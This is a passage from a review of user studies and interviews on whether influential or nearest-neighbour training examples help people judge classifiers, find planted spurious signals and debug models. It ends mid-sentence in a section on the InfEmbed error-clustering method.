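Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people could notice a fault like this without being told about it. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of one age group. They created faulty models by adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to images from other classes led it to put more than 85% of them in that class, and as normal if it put no more than 10% there.

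They tested influence functions in an experiment with people as well as in their automatic tests. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend each of a set of dog-breed identification models for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either the most influential training images, SmoothGrad (which highlights the parts of an image that affect the output), TCAV (which measures how much the model relies on a concept chosen in advance) or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

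| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who received no warning, those who saw influential images rated both the faulty model and the normal model a point lower than those who saw only predictions. Adebayo and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant. The examples made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Even participants who had received the warning gave both models a median of 3. Medians on a five-point scale are crude and could hide a small difference, but they give no sign of a useful one.

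In Zhou's experiment, influential examples raised trust in an accurate model, whereas here they lowered people's willingness to recommend a normal one. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but neither supports the idea that examples reliably help people judge which models to trust.

The automatic tests suggest why the participants struggled. When a test image contained the planted signal, a faulty model's most influential training images tended to contain it too. For ordinary test images, the researchers' measure could not distinguish a faulty model's list from a normal model's. To find the fault, a user would therefore have to pick a test image with the signal and then notice the same signal in the training images, and someone who doesn't suspect a hospital tag has no particular reason to do either.

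A faulty model's list of influential examples can look more reassuring than a sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked images that belonged to the test image's true class. People might take a high share as a sign that the model had learned the right thing, but the share went up in the faulty models. For example, if a tag appears only on X-rays of one age group, the top-ranked images for a model that relies on the tag may all be tagged X-rays from that group. Their labels would all match, so a user checking for wrong labels would see nothing amiss.

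Influence scores can be unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers trained a simpler model to imitate each network and computed the scores on the imitation. This is an important limitation in a test of influence functions, because the examples shown to participants described a different model from the one they were assessing, even though the two models' outputs had a high correlation of 0.87. Participants may have failed because influential examples are unhelpful, or partly because these examples didn't reflect the real model closely enough.

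### Finding planted words in film reviews

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, gave people an easier task. Participants knew that the model had learned a misleading pattern, and they had to find it. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the training reviews, the researchers had planted words that revealed the label. These were six neutral adjectives, six common first names, or gendered pronouns (male in positive reviews and female in negative ones). In the test reviews, the planted adjectives and pronouns occurred with both labels, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes.

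Nine graduate students who worked on language or machine learning each completed three tasks. Each task used a different kind of planted word and a different explanation. The students saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, then named the words they suspected and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own text to see how the model classified it.

One explanation showed the training reviews ranked highest by RelatIF, the version of influence that corrects for outliers. Another, integrated gradients, highlighted the important words in the misclassified review. The third combined the two approaches by showing the influential training reviews and highlighting the words that made them influential.

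| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Influential reviews alone were almost useless for finding the planted words. The group scored 3.7%, which is what it would get if one person found a third of the words and the other eight found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most participants gave up early, because they had to read whole reviews and guess what made each one influential. These specialists knew that a pattern had been planted and still rarely found it, so ordinary users are unlikely to spot one they don't expect.

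The combined display's result is more encouraging, because it suggests that influential examples contain useful information that people cannot easily extract unaided. But the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% comes from only nine people, and some kinds of planted word may have been easier to find than others. Participants also tried more texts of their own with the combined display. It may have helped by giving them ideas to test, but an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one answer would rarely run 28 tests first. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it isn't clear how many planted words people would have found just by testing the model.

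The benefit may not depend on influence, either. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to predict that it does when the sentences share words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for this known shortcut in a separate automatic test. When training examples were chosen by similarity, the top highlighted word appeared in both sentences in 72% to 81% of cases, depending on the highlighting method, compared with 38% to 40% when examples were chosen by RelatIF. The user study included only the RelatIF version, so nobody knows whether similar reviews with highlighted words would have helped the participants even more.

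The study used only reviews that the model had got wrong. This suits the search for a fault, but participants had no correct predictions to reject by mistake.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would show people a mixture of right and wrong outputs without telling them which was which, and record which ones they accepted. It would compare four displays:

- the training examples with the highest influence scores
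- the nearest neighbours of the query
- random training examples
- no examples

Comparing influential examples with nearest neighbours tests whether the extra computation needed for influence helps the user. If both help equally, a similarity search would be enough. The random examples test whether people respond merely to seeing supporting evidence. For a classifier, the random examples should have the same label as the model's output, since a mixture of spam and legitimate email would look less supportive than the other lists simply because some labels didn't match. All the lists should have the same length, layout and heading, and the heading should not claim that the examples caused the output.

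Half of the participants using each display should also see the model's confidence. Wrong outputs often have lower confidence, so a user who sees a probability of 0.55 already has a reason to doubt the output. If influential examples help only when the confidence is hidden, a developer could get the same benefit by showing the confidence instead. The outputs should keep their natural range of confidence, because matching right and wrong outputs on confidence would prevent participants from using it to tell them apart.

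Across participants, each output should appear with every display, but each participant should see it only once. Participants who can answer the question themselves should do so before seeing the model's output, so that researchers can separate reliance from prior agreement. This is harder with long replies from a language model, because many users could not have written them. Participants could instead accept the reply, reject it or spend time checking it. Researchers also need to test language models separately because every model in the studies above was a classifier. A pretraining passage usually has no label, so users can't look for wrong labels, and they may have to read several hundred words to see why a passage is on the list.

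Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should retrain the model to check that the influential examples really affect its outputs. Otherwise a negative result would be ambiguous, as it is for the imitation models in Adebayo's experiment. Retraining would be practical for a small classifier or for a language model with a short fine-tuning run. In the second case, exact methods such as MAGIC have predicted the effects of retraining well.

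The main result should be the gap between two acceptance rates. Let a be the share of right outputs that people accept, b the share of wrong outputs they accept, and p the share of all outputs that are right. If rejecting a wrong output leads to the right decision, as it does when there are only two options, then the share of correct decisions is

p a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

In a balanced mixture, p is ½ and this becomes ½ + (a − b)/2, so a display can improve decisions only by widening the gap between a and b. With a realistic mixture, a display can improve decisions without helping anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones, as these invented results show.

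| Display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions, half of outputs right | Correct decisions, 90% of outputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Raises all acceptance | 90% | 70% | 60% | 84% |
| Lowers all acceptance | 70% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| Exposes some errors | 80% | 45% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

When 90% of the outputs are right, just persuading people to accept more of them gives the best decisions in the table, because people were already rejecting too many right answers. Researchers who measured only final accuracy with such a model could therefore conclude that an explanation gave people insight when it had only persuaded them. Similarly, more trust in Zhou's accurate model may have been good for the water company even if the charts didn't show which predictions were wrong.

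A balanced mixture avoids this problem, but people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Telling every participant how often the model is right would make what people have to guess more similar across the displays. A second group could also work with a realistic mixture, to check that the acceptance rates are similar. If the model is 90% accurate, a display that makes people reject one more of every hundred right outputs must also make them reject nine more of every hundred wrong outputs to keep the number of correct decisions the same.

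The experiment would need to be much larger than most so far. Suppose people accept about 80% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in that gap between two displays, the experiment would need roughly 630 judgements of right outputs and 630 of wrong ones for each display. That makes about 5,000 judgements, or 125 people judging 40 outputs each. The actual number would be higher, because judgements by the same person, or of the same output, tend to be similar. Testing whether the benefit of influential examples depends on showing the model's confidence would take about four times as many judgements for an effect of the same size.

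## Experiments that showed similar training examples to people

A larger group of experiments shows people nearest-neighbour examples instead of influential ones. These experiments test whether people can use training examples at all when they judge a model, though not whether influence scores pick good examples. Some also count how often people accepted right and wrong outputs. If people struggle with examples that visibly resemble the query, they will probably struggle more with influential ones, which may look nothing like it. For the same reason, success with neighbours would be weaker evidence about influential examples than failure would.

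### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online to decide whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half of them saw photographs from the 1,000 varied categories of ImageNet, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Each photograph was shown with the classifier's label and confidence.

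One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation. The other three groups each saw a different kind of heatmap. Two kinds, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, mark the parts of the photograph that mattered to the classifier. The third marks whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

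| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |

Neighbours gave the best result on ImageNet and nearly the worst on dogs, where they did significantly worse than confidence alone (p < 0.024). On ImageNet, they did significantly better than two of the heatmaps, but the paper doesn't report a significant advantage over confidence alone.

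Before every question, all participants, including the group without neighbours, saw three random training images of the predicted class. The experiment therefore tests whether examples that resemble the query help more than random ones with the same label. On dogs, the similar examples made participants perform worse.

These scores depend on the mixture of photographs. The classifier had labelled a third of them correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make the classifier fail. Because about two-thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, better than any group did on the dog photographs. In such a mixture, a display that makes people more willing to accept all labels lowers their score. Showing the neighbours may have had this effect with the dog photographs, but overall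 accuracy is not enough to confirm it.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, and compared them with a rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people who saw the confidence did worse than the rule, with or without a heatmap. This may be because most people can see that a photograph does not show a toaster, but few can tell one terrier from another.

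### Accepting and rejecting bird labels

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, report results separately for right and wrong labels. They asked 355 people to check a classifier's labels for 200 bird species, with about 60 people seeing each display. Half of the labels were right. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence and, before each question, six images of the predicted species.

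The groups also had different classifiers. One group used an ordinary neural network and saw no similar training images. Another used a classifier that labels a photograph by finding the 20 training images most similar to it and taking their most common label. That group saw up to five of the 20 images, all with that label. Two other classifiers re-ranked the candidate images by comparing small patches, such as parts of a bird's head or wing. Their users saw five images with boxes around the matching patches.

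*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varied which classes the neighbours came from. In one group, 33 people saw neighbours from the predicted species only. Another 27 people saw five neighbours, one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. If it had labelled a bird a Caspian tern, they could compare the photograph with several kinds of tern. All 60 participants came from the researchers' own institution, and none did the task without neighbours.

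The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong labels in both experiments. For the patches, it gives the more successful of the two versions. The last column applies these rates to a classifier that is right 85% of the time, about as accurate as the 2022 classifiers were on ordinary test images.

| Experiment and display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Gap (points) | Correct decisions if 85% of labels are right |
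|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no neighbours | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 | 82.6% |
| 2022, neighbours from the predicted species | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 | 86.8% |
| 2022, neighbours with matching patches | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 | 81.1% |
| 2023, neighbours from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 | 80.7% |
| 2023, neighbours from five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 | 75.2% |

(The 96.3% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 64.75% and its 33.2% rejection of wrong labels. *PCNN* cites the same experiment for an 81.5% acceptance of wrong labels, but that appears to be the rate for right and wrong labels together.)

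Seeing neighbours from the predicted species made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. The gap in acceptance between the two did not widen, so the neighbours did not help people tell right labels from wrong ones. The explanation was unusually faithful in one respect, because these neighbours really did determine the label. But users saw only the neighbours that had voted for the winning species. Those that had voted for another species were never shown, although they lowered the confidence figure, which was the winner's share of the 20 votes.

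The matching patches did widen the gap. Different classifiers make different mistakes, so part of the difference between groups could come from the birds they saw. A better comparison is with a group that saw the same neighbours as the patch group, but with the boxes hidden. Its overall accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 69.7% for the group that saw the boxes and 65.5% for the group that saw no neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patch classifiers helped partly by choosing more varied images. The hidden-box result counts against this, because the same images did not help without the boxes.

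Showing five species instead of one had a larger effect. People rejected 49% of the wrong labels, up from 22%, but they also rejected 20% of the right ones, up from 9%.

Someone who switched from one species to five would make 27 more correct decisions per hundred wrong labels and 11 fewer per hundred right ones, so switching would improve overall accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. The classifier in *PCNN* was right 89% of the time. In the last column of the table, the display with the most persuasive neighbours ranks first and is the only one to beat accepting every label, which would give 85%. These figures are only a rough guide, since people might become less suspicious if they saw fewer mistakes.

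The 2022 experiment also included everyday categories, where seeing the neighbours seemed to make people less accurate. Those who saw them were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the group that didn't. This is the reverse of the 2021 result, but the two are hard to compare because everyone in 2021 judged the same classifier, while the 2022 group without neighbours judged a different one, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

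### Predicting when a classifier will fail

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as being about baseball. Nearly everyone could correctly identify baseball photographs without help, so predicting the classifier's output amounted to predicting its mistakes.

Participants saw three rounds of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 in every round. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw the four images closest to each photograph according to the classifier's features. In the third round, this group correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for the group that saw only the photographs. The improvement was highly significant, but a person who always expected the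 classifier to be right would have scored 14.

People seem to have treated the neighbours roughly as votes. Participants who saw the neighbours predicted the classifier's answer better than the other group did when most neighbours belonged to the category the classifier chose, and worse when few did. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately picked many photographs with neighbours from the other category, so the neighbours' categories could differ from what the participant saw.

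Seeing the neighbours also changed what people thought the photographs showed. Participants gave their own label for every photograph, and the group without neighbours was right about 98% of the time throughout. The other group's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. On one photograph, 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who saw the photograph alone.

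This side effect is serious because users need their own idea of the right label to catch a wrong one. If the model confuses two kinds of image because it represents them similarly, the nearest neighbours it finds will tend to reflect the same confusion, and a user who studies them may start to confuse the two kinds as well.

### Decisions about incomes and professions

The most favourable evidence for examples comes from a small study in which people talked through their decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people either to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess a person's profession from an online biography. Participants first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with a model's predictions, ten of which were right.

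For half of the cases, the display showed which features had counted for or against the prediction, using bars for incomes and coloured words for biographies. For the other half, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the true answer and the model's prediction for each. Copying those two people's true answers would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so participants had to think about the examples to benefit from them.

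With the feature display, participants were no more accurate than they had been alone, and they relied too much on wrong predictions. With the neighbours, they followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model alone. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. Each person saw only three wrong predictions with each display, 78 in total. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the neighbours helped more than a prediction alone would have. Most participants used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

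The recordings suggest why the displays differed. Participants overrode a prediction when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when the explanation relied on something they thought irrelevant, or when they saw a sign that the case was beyond the model's ability. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.

Colouring words in the biography made it harder for participants to form their own view of the case, and one complained that the colours made people "think less". The similar training examples appeared beside the case, so participants could read the case first and ignore the examples if they were already sure. When they did use the examples, they asked whether the two people were similar in ways that mattered, such as working hours and education. An example that the model had misjudged could also serve as a warning, but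 only if the display included the model's past predictions along with the true answers.

By contrast, another study of decisions, Wang and Yin (2021), found examples less effective than feature-based explanations at helping people rely on a model appropriately, according to Chen and colleagues. They note that the studies they reviewed used different kinds of examples, tasks and data, any of which could explain the disagreement.

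### A confidence score as the benchmark

Examples take up more space and time than a single number, so they should help people more to be worth showing. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the effect of showing a number. They asked 72 people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants gave their own answer, then chose between it and the model's. Some of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people.

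Without this confidence score, people chose the model's answer about equally often whether the model was confident or not. With the score, they chose the model's answer more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, so their trust followed its reliability more closely. In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how each attribute affected the prediction, with no confidence score. Their trust did not vary with the model's confidence. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the chart contained no training examples, so the result provides little direct evidence about neighbours.

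The confidence score helped people calibrate when to follow the model, but it had no significant effect on their final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the cases where the model was unsure were also hard for people. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75% of the time, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence.

When a question has two possible answers, an accurate confidence score never falls below 50%, so even a score of 55% is a reason to accept the model's answer unless the person knows something about the case that the model doesn't account for. A training example could sometimes supply that knowledge, which a confidence score cannot, for instance by showing that the model learned from a mislabelled case.

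Everyone in the 2021 and 2022 image experiments saw the confidence score, so the results measure what neighbours add to it. On ImageNet in 2021, showing the three neighbours raised overall accuracy by 3.6 points, but on dog breeds it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. On birds, the 2022 group that saw plain neighbours scored slightly below the group without them.

### Examples shown in advance

Developers could also use examples to teach people about a model before they rely on it. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) showed 20 training images, with the model's labels and heatmaps, to 100 people. Half of them saw images chosen to correct the mistakes that someone with a certain level of knowledge would make. The other half saw images chosen by an earlier method that treats all users alike.

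Participants then predicted the model's labels for new images. On traffic signs, the tailored examples improved their accuracy by 11.5 points (p = 0.007). On birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. On the six bird images the model got wrong, people who saw the tailored examples predicted its label 46.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the other group. Every participant saw examples, so the study shows that the choice of examples can matter but not how much people learned from them.

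A larger experiment found almost no effect from examples shown in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess an AI system that looks for skin cancer. During the introduction, participants in the first four groups saw either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, one of each, or no examples. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

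Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each one was. The examples alone had no significant effect on trust or on how closely trust matched the system's performance. It also made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Only the group that learned about the system's weakness differed from the group without examples. This difference appeared in ratings of individual predictions but not in a general trust questionnaire, and some analyses did not show it.

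These examples were sample outputs, not training cases similar to the photograph in question, so the result doesn't apply directly to nearest neighbours. It does suggest that people need more than a couple of typical cases to learn when to trust a system, and that showing them how it fails may help more.

Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because they never found out which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance on that person's cases. Someone who gave every prediction the same rating would look well calibrated on one set of cases and badly calibrated on another.

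The system also used training examples in a way that the experiment did not test. Beside each prediction, everyone saw a reliability score, calculated from how well the photograph fitted with its nearest neighbours inside the network. A low score meant that the photograph was unlike the training data. This warns users without requiring them to compare images of skin lesions, which most people could not do well. But users have to trust the score, and cannot see whether a mislabelled example lies behind it.

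### Why similar examples help or mislead

People can spot a possible error when the training examples they are shown look unlike the input. If a model labels a photograph "lorikeet" but the closest lorikeets in its training data look different from it, the user has a reason to doubt the label. Chen and colleagues note that when examples helped people find errors in earlier studies, they usually did so in this way.

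If the neighbours all come from the predicted class, their labels always match the prediction, so they can reveal an error only by looking different from the photograph. In the bird experiments, the training data contained about 30 images of each species. When the model confuses two similar species, one of the 30 images of the wrongly predicted species will often have the same pose, colours and background as the photograph. A search for similar images favours such close matches, so it tends to remove the mismatch that would have warned the user.

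In one case from the 2022 experiment, two classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the wrong label, while all three who saw matching patches marked with boxes rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some of the boxes fell on background or uninformative areas, which made users doubt the comparison. A display that shows the model's weak reasons may therefore work better than one that shows only a good overall resemblance. The boxes probably also led people to reject some correct labels, since a model can be right for partly irrelevant reasons.

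Neighbours from several classes also restore the disagreement, by showing the user which alternatives to consider. A person who had never heard of an elegant tern can now compare it with a Caspian one. But the comparison's usefulness depends on how well the user can tell which differences matter. People who can't tell may become less sure of everything, which would explain why the five-species display made people accept fewer right labels as well as fewer wrong ones.

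In all of these cases, the user has to judge whether the resemblance is relevant. This is easier when users already know the categories, as with many everyday objects, or understand what makes two cases comparable, as with working hours and income. It is harder with dog breeds and bird species, where a similar pose or background may be irrelevant and the decisive difference may be a stripe on the belly. Effort also matters, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which people weighed the work of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the model's answer.

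The experiments suggest that examples help most when users know the subject, can form their own view first, and see examples that can contradict the model. Examples do the most harm when the classes look alike, users know little about them, and every example supports the model's answer. These patterns come from studies that differ in many other ways, and no single experiment varied all of these conditions.

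A list of the training examples that most supported a model's output is one-sided, like a set of neighbours from only the predicted class. Adding the examples that most opposed the output might work like adding neighbours from other species, and could likewise lead people to reject more right answers.

Most of these results come from experiments with photographs, which people can compare at a glance. The only text was the biographies in Chen's study, which were short enough to read in a minute or two. The training passages that influenced a chatbot's reply would take longer to compare, and a passage can share nearly all of its words with the reply and still contradict it on the one fact the user wants to check.

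## Interviews and surveys of developers and users

Interviews can show who might want an explanation and for what, whereas experiments on reliance begin with one already built. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who used machine learning at work. (Elisa Nguyen, the lead author, is not one of the Nguyens behind the bird experiments.) Six built models, three for health care and one each for self-driving vehicles, telecommunications and automated image analysis. The other four only used models. Two worked in human resources and used chatbots, one was a doctor who used a tool that supports diagnosis, and one worked in health care and used a chatbot and a tool that sorts data into groups.

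None of the ten had heard of training data attribution, so none had used it.

### How developers find faults now

The developers mostly chose standard model designs and spent their time on the data. Two said that when a model goes wrong, they check the data before the model. The developer of self-driving vehicles described collecting more data as a common fix. Developers often lack the expertise to recognise a model's mistakes, so they also depend on its users to report them. One said, "business have to tell me".

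They described wrong labels, missing labels, outdated records, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and new data that no longer resembled the training data. A list of influential examples could expose a wrong label or an outdated record. It is less useful for the other faults, because missing data can't appear on a list, and if software has misread every date in a column, no single example stands out.

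Some of the developers already used explanation tools such as SHAP, which scores each feature of an input by its contribution to the prediction. They used these tools without modifying them, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people will adopt a new method only if it is easy to set up. At least one company, Seekr, now sells such a tool. Its documentation page *Training data attribution* describes a feature for models fine-tuned on its platform after 22 September 2025. The feature returns the influential fine-tuning examples and labels the influence of each as high, medium or low. These labels are simple to read, but they hide how much the output depended on an example.

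### What end users expected

The end users' main difficulty was knowing when to trust the model. One chatbot user wanted to learn about unfamiliar subjects, and so couldn't tell whether the model's answers were right. The chatbot users didn't know what data their models had learned from. When the researchers explained the idea of showing training examples, these users were interested in examples that would add information to an answer or teach them to ask better questions.

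The doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's, to help decide how far to trust a prediction. Heatmaps had been disappointing, because highlighting a region of a lung scan as collapsed didn't explain why the model had ruled out fluid around the lung. Examples supporting each of the two diagnoses might explain that better than examples supporting only the chosen one. But the doctor also said there was hardly time to look at explanations, and called a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

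None of these requests clearly requires influence scores. A nearest-neighbour search could find similar patients, and a web search could add information to a chatbot's answer. The end users wanted help with their current task, while the developers wanted to know what to fix.

### A description of the whole training set

End users who know nothing about a model's training data might benefit more from a summary of it than from a few examples. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed such a summary by adapting datasheets, the standard documents that describe a dataset to specialists. Users could open questions and answers about how the data was collected, which people it covered, what uses it suited and what problems it might have, along with some general information.

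Anik and Bunt first showed a prototype to 17 people, only two of whom were experts in machine learning. All 17 liked the idea, and 16 thought such an explanation could affect their trust in a system. Nine had not known that machine-learning systems could be unfair. One participant had assumed a computer program would be fair because computers are accurate. Another said the information would increase trust unless it revealed gaps or errors in the data, in which case the trust would disappear. This answer is encouraging because it suggests trust that depends on what the explanation contains.

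In a second study, 27 people with varying knowledge of machine learning considered four systems. They reported that the explanations made them think about how a system had been trained and affected how much they trusted it, and that this mattered most when the stakes were high. Some experts doubted that other people would understand the information, but the non-experts found it clear and useful. Anik and Bunt conclude that such explanations can influence how trustworthy people judge a system to be and help them assess its fairness.

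The same description of the training data accompanies every output, so it can't identify the wrong ones by itself. But it can help a user who knows something about the case. For example, someone who reads that a speech-recognition system was trained on very few older speakers has a reason to check its transcript of an older person's speech more carefully. A list of the training examples that most supported the transcript might not reveal that shortage.

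### A mock debugging tool

After the ten interviews, Elisa Nguyen's group focused on developers. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports those interviews again and adds an interactive survey of 31 people who had built models.

Participants imagined that they worked for a company with two products, an app that identifies birds and an app that scores applicants for credit. For each product, a mock debugging tool showed one of the model's mistakes beside training examples relevant to it. Participants could change three settings:

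- **The change to the training data.** The tool could show the effect of removing examples, changing their labels to the next most likely class, or giving them ten times the weight.
- **The measure of the effect.** This could be the loss, the probability of the true class or the probability of the class that the model had wrongly predicted.
- **The number of training examples**, from one to ten.

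They then submitted the combination that best helped them understand the mistake, and explained their choice. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

| Setting | Choice | Bird app (30 answers) | Credit app (31 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Remove | 10 | 13 |
| | Change the label | 9 | 5 |
| | Ten times the weight | 11 | 13 |
| Measure | Loss | 18 | 11 |
| | Probability of the true class | 9 | 7 |
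| | Probability of the predicted class | 3 | 13 |
| Number of examples | One or two | 0 | 0 |
| | Three to nine | 10 | 12 |
| | Ten | 20 | 19 |

The clearest result is that participants preferred groups of examples. They said that several examples gave them a better overview of the mistake and let them check their own theory about it, but they also wanted the group to be small enough to manage. Ten was the largest size they could choose, so some who chose it may have wanted more.

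Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant preference for any change or measure. But for the bird app, a standard chi-squared test on the counts 18, 9 and 3 gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the preference for the loss there may be real.

Participants chose changes according to what they thought had gone wrong. For instance, those who blamed a lack of variety in the training data often wanted to add new examples, and removing existing ones would not have added variety. Others tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model's performance most. They seem to have treated the tool as a way to repair the model, and a repair can work without revealing what caused the original mistake.

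### Did the methods come before the need?

Nguyen and colleagues argue from their results that the field has concentrated on computing one quantity with less computation, the change in loss after removing a single training example, without asking whether anyone needs it. None of the 61 submitted combinations matched that definition, because nobody chose a single example. Only 11 combined removal and loss with a group of examples. The researchers see the same pattern in heatmaps and similar tools, which people developed for years before testing whether they were useful in practice.

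People who build these methods could reply that several of the choices use the same calculation. In the influence formula, removing an example changes its weight by −1/n, and giving it ten times the weight changes it by +9/n. Both predictions use the same influence score, so the two settings rank the examples in opposite orders. To predict the effect of a changed label, a developer subtracts the score of the original example and adds the score of the relabelled one.

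The measures also overlap. The usual loss falls as the true class's probability rises, so for a single mistake these two measures rank the same examples in opposite order. The credit app has only two classes, so the probability of the wrongly predicted class is one minus that of the true class. All three measures therefore give the same ranking there, apart from its direction, and participants who disagreed about the measure were disagreeing about which number they preferred to read.

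Builders could also argue that accuracy has to come first. The survey's participants asked for reliable scores, and researchers would learn little about accurate lists from a user study with inaccurate ones. Some builders also have purposes other than helping a developer fix a bird app. *Training Data Attribution*, a June 2024 report based on research that the Future of Life Foundation commissioned, examines the methods as a possible way to reduce extreme risks from AI. The two kinds of work are compatible in any case. Nguyen has since spent several months in Roger Grosse's research group and co-wrote the paper on ASTRA, a method for more accurate scores.

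This reply answers the complaint about removal and loss fairly well, at least where the linear formula holds, but it doesn't address the complaint about groups or the doctor's lack of time. Researchers had shown people influential examples before 2024, in the experiments on trust and fault-finding, but they were testing displays they had already designed. Asking developers what they needed might have led sooner to tools that compare many mistakes at once.

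### Grouping mistakes by their causes

Several participants in the survey pointed out that a single mistake may be part of a wider problem, and wanted to study similar mistakes together. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) had already presented a method for this, InfEmbed. It groups test cases that the training data influenced in similar ways, on the theory that mistakes in the same group have the same cause.

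They give the example of a model that detects hip fractures and is moved from one hospital to another. It might fail on X-rays with marks characteristic of a particular scanner, and on an unfamiliar group of patients. A developer who saw all the mistakes together might miss both patterns.

In principle, one could list every training example's influence score for each test case and group the cases with similar lists. But each list would be as long as the training set. InfEmbed instead gives every example x a short vector, its influence embedding:

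μ(x) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(x)

M contains a limited number of directions in the space of parameters, and Λ contains the curvature along each of them. Together they approximate the inverse Hessian as MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, so the influence score of training example z on query q is the dot product μ(z) · μ(q). For two queries, the scores of any training example therefore differ by

μ(z) · (μ(q₁) − μ(q₂))

If two queries have nearly the same embedding, every training example has nearly the same influence on both. InfEmbed then groups the embeddings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. In a second version, the developer sets a rule, such as "at least 50 cases with accuracy below 60%", and the method keeps splitting the groups until it finds some that meet it.

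A simplified case shows what the method puts together. If only the network's last layer counts and the curvature is ignored, two test cases are close when the following product is large:

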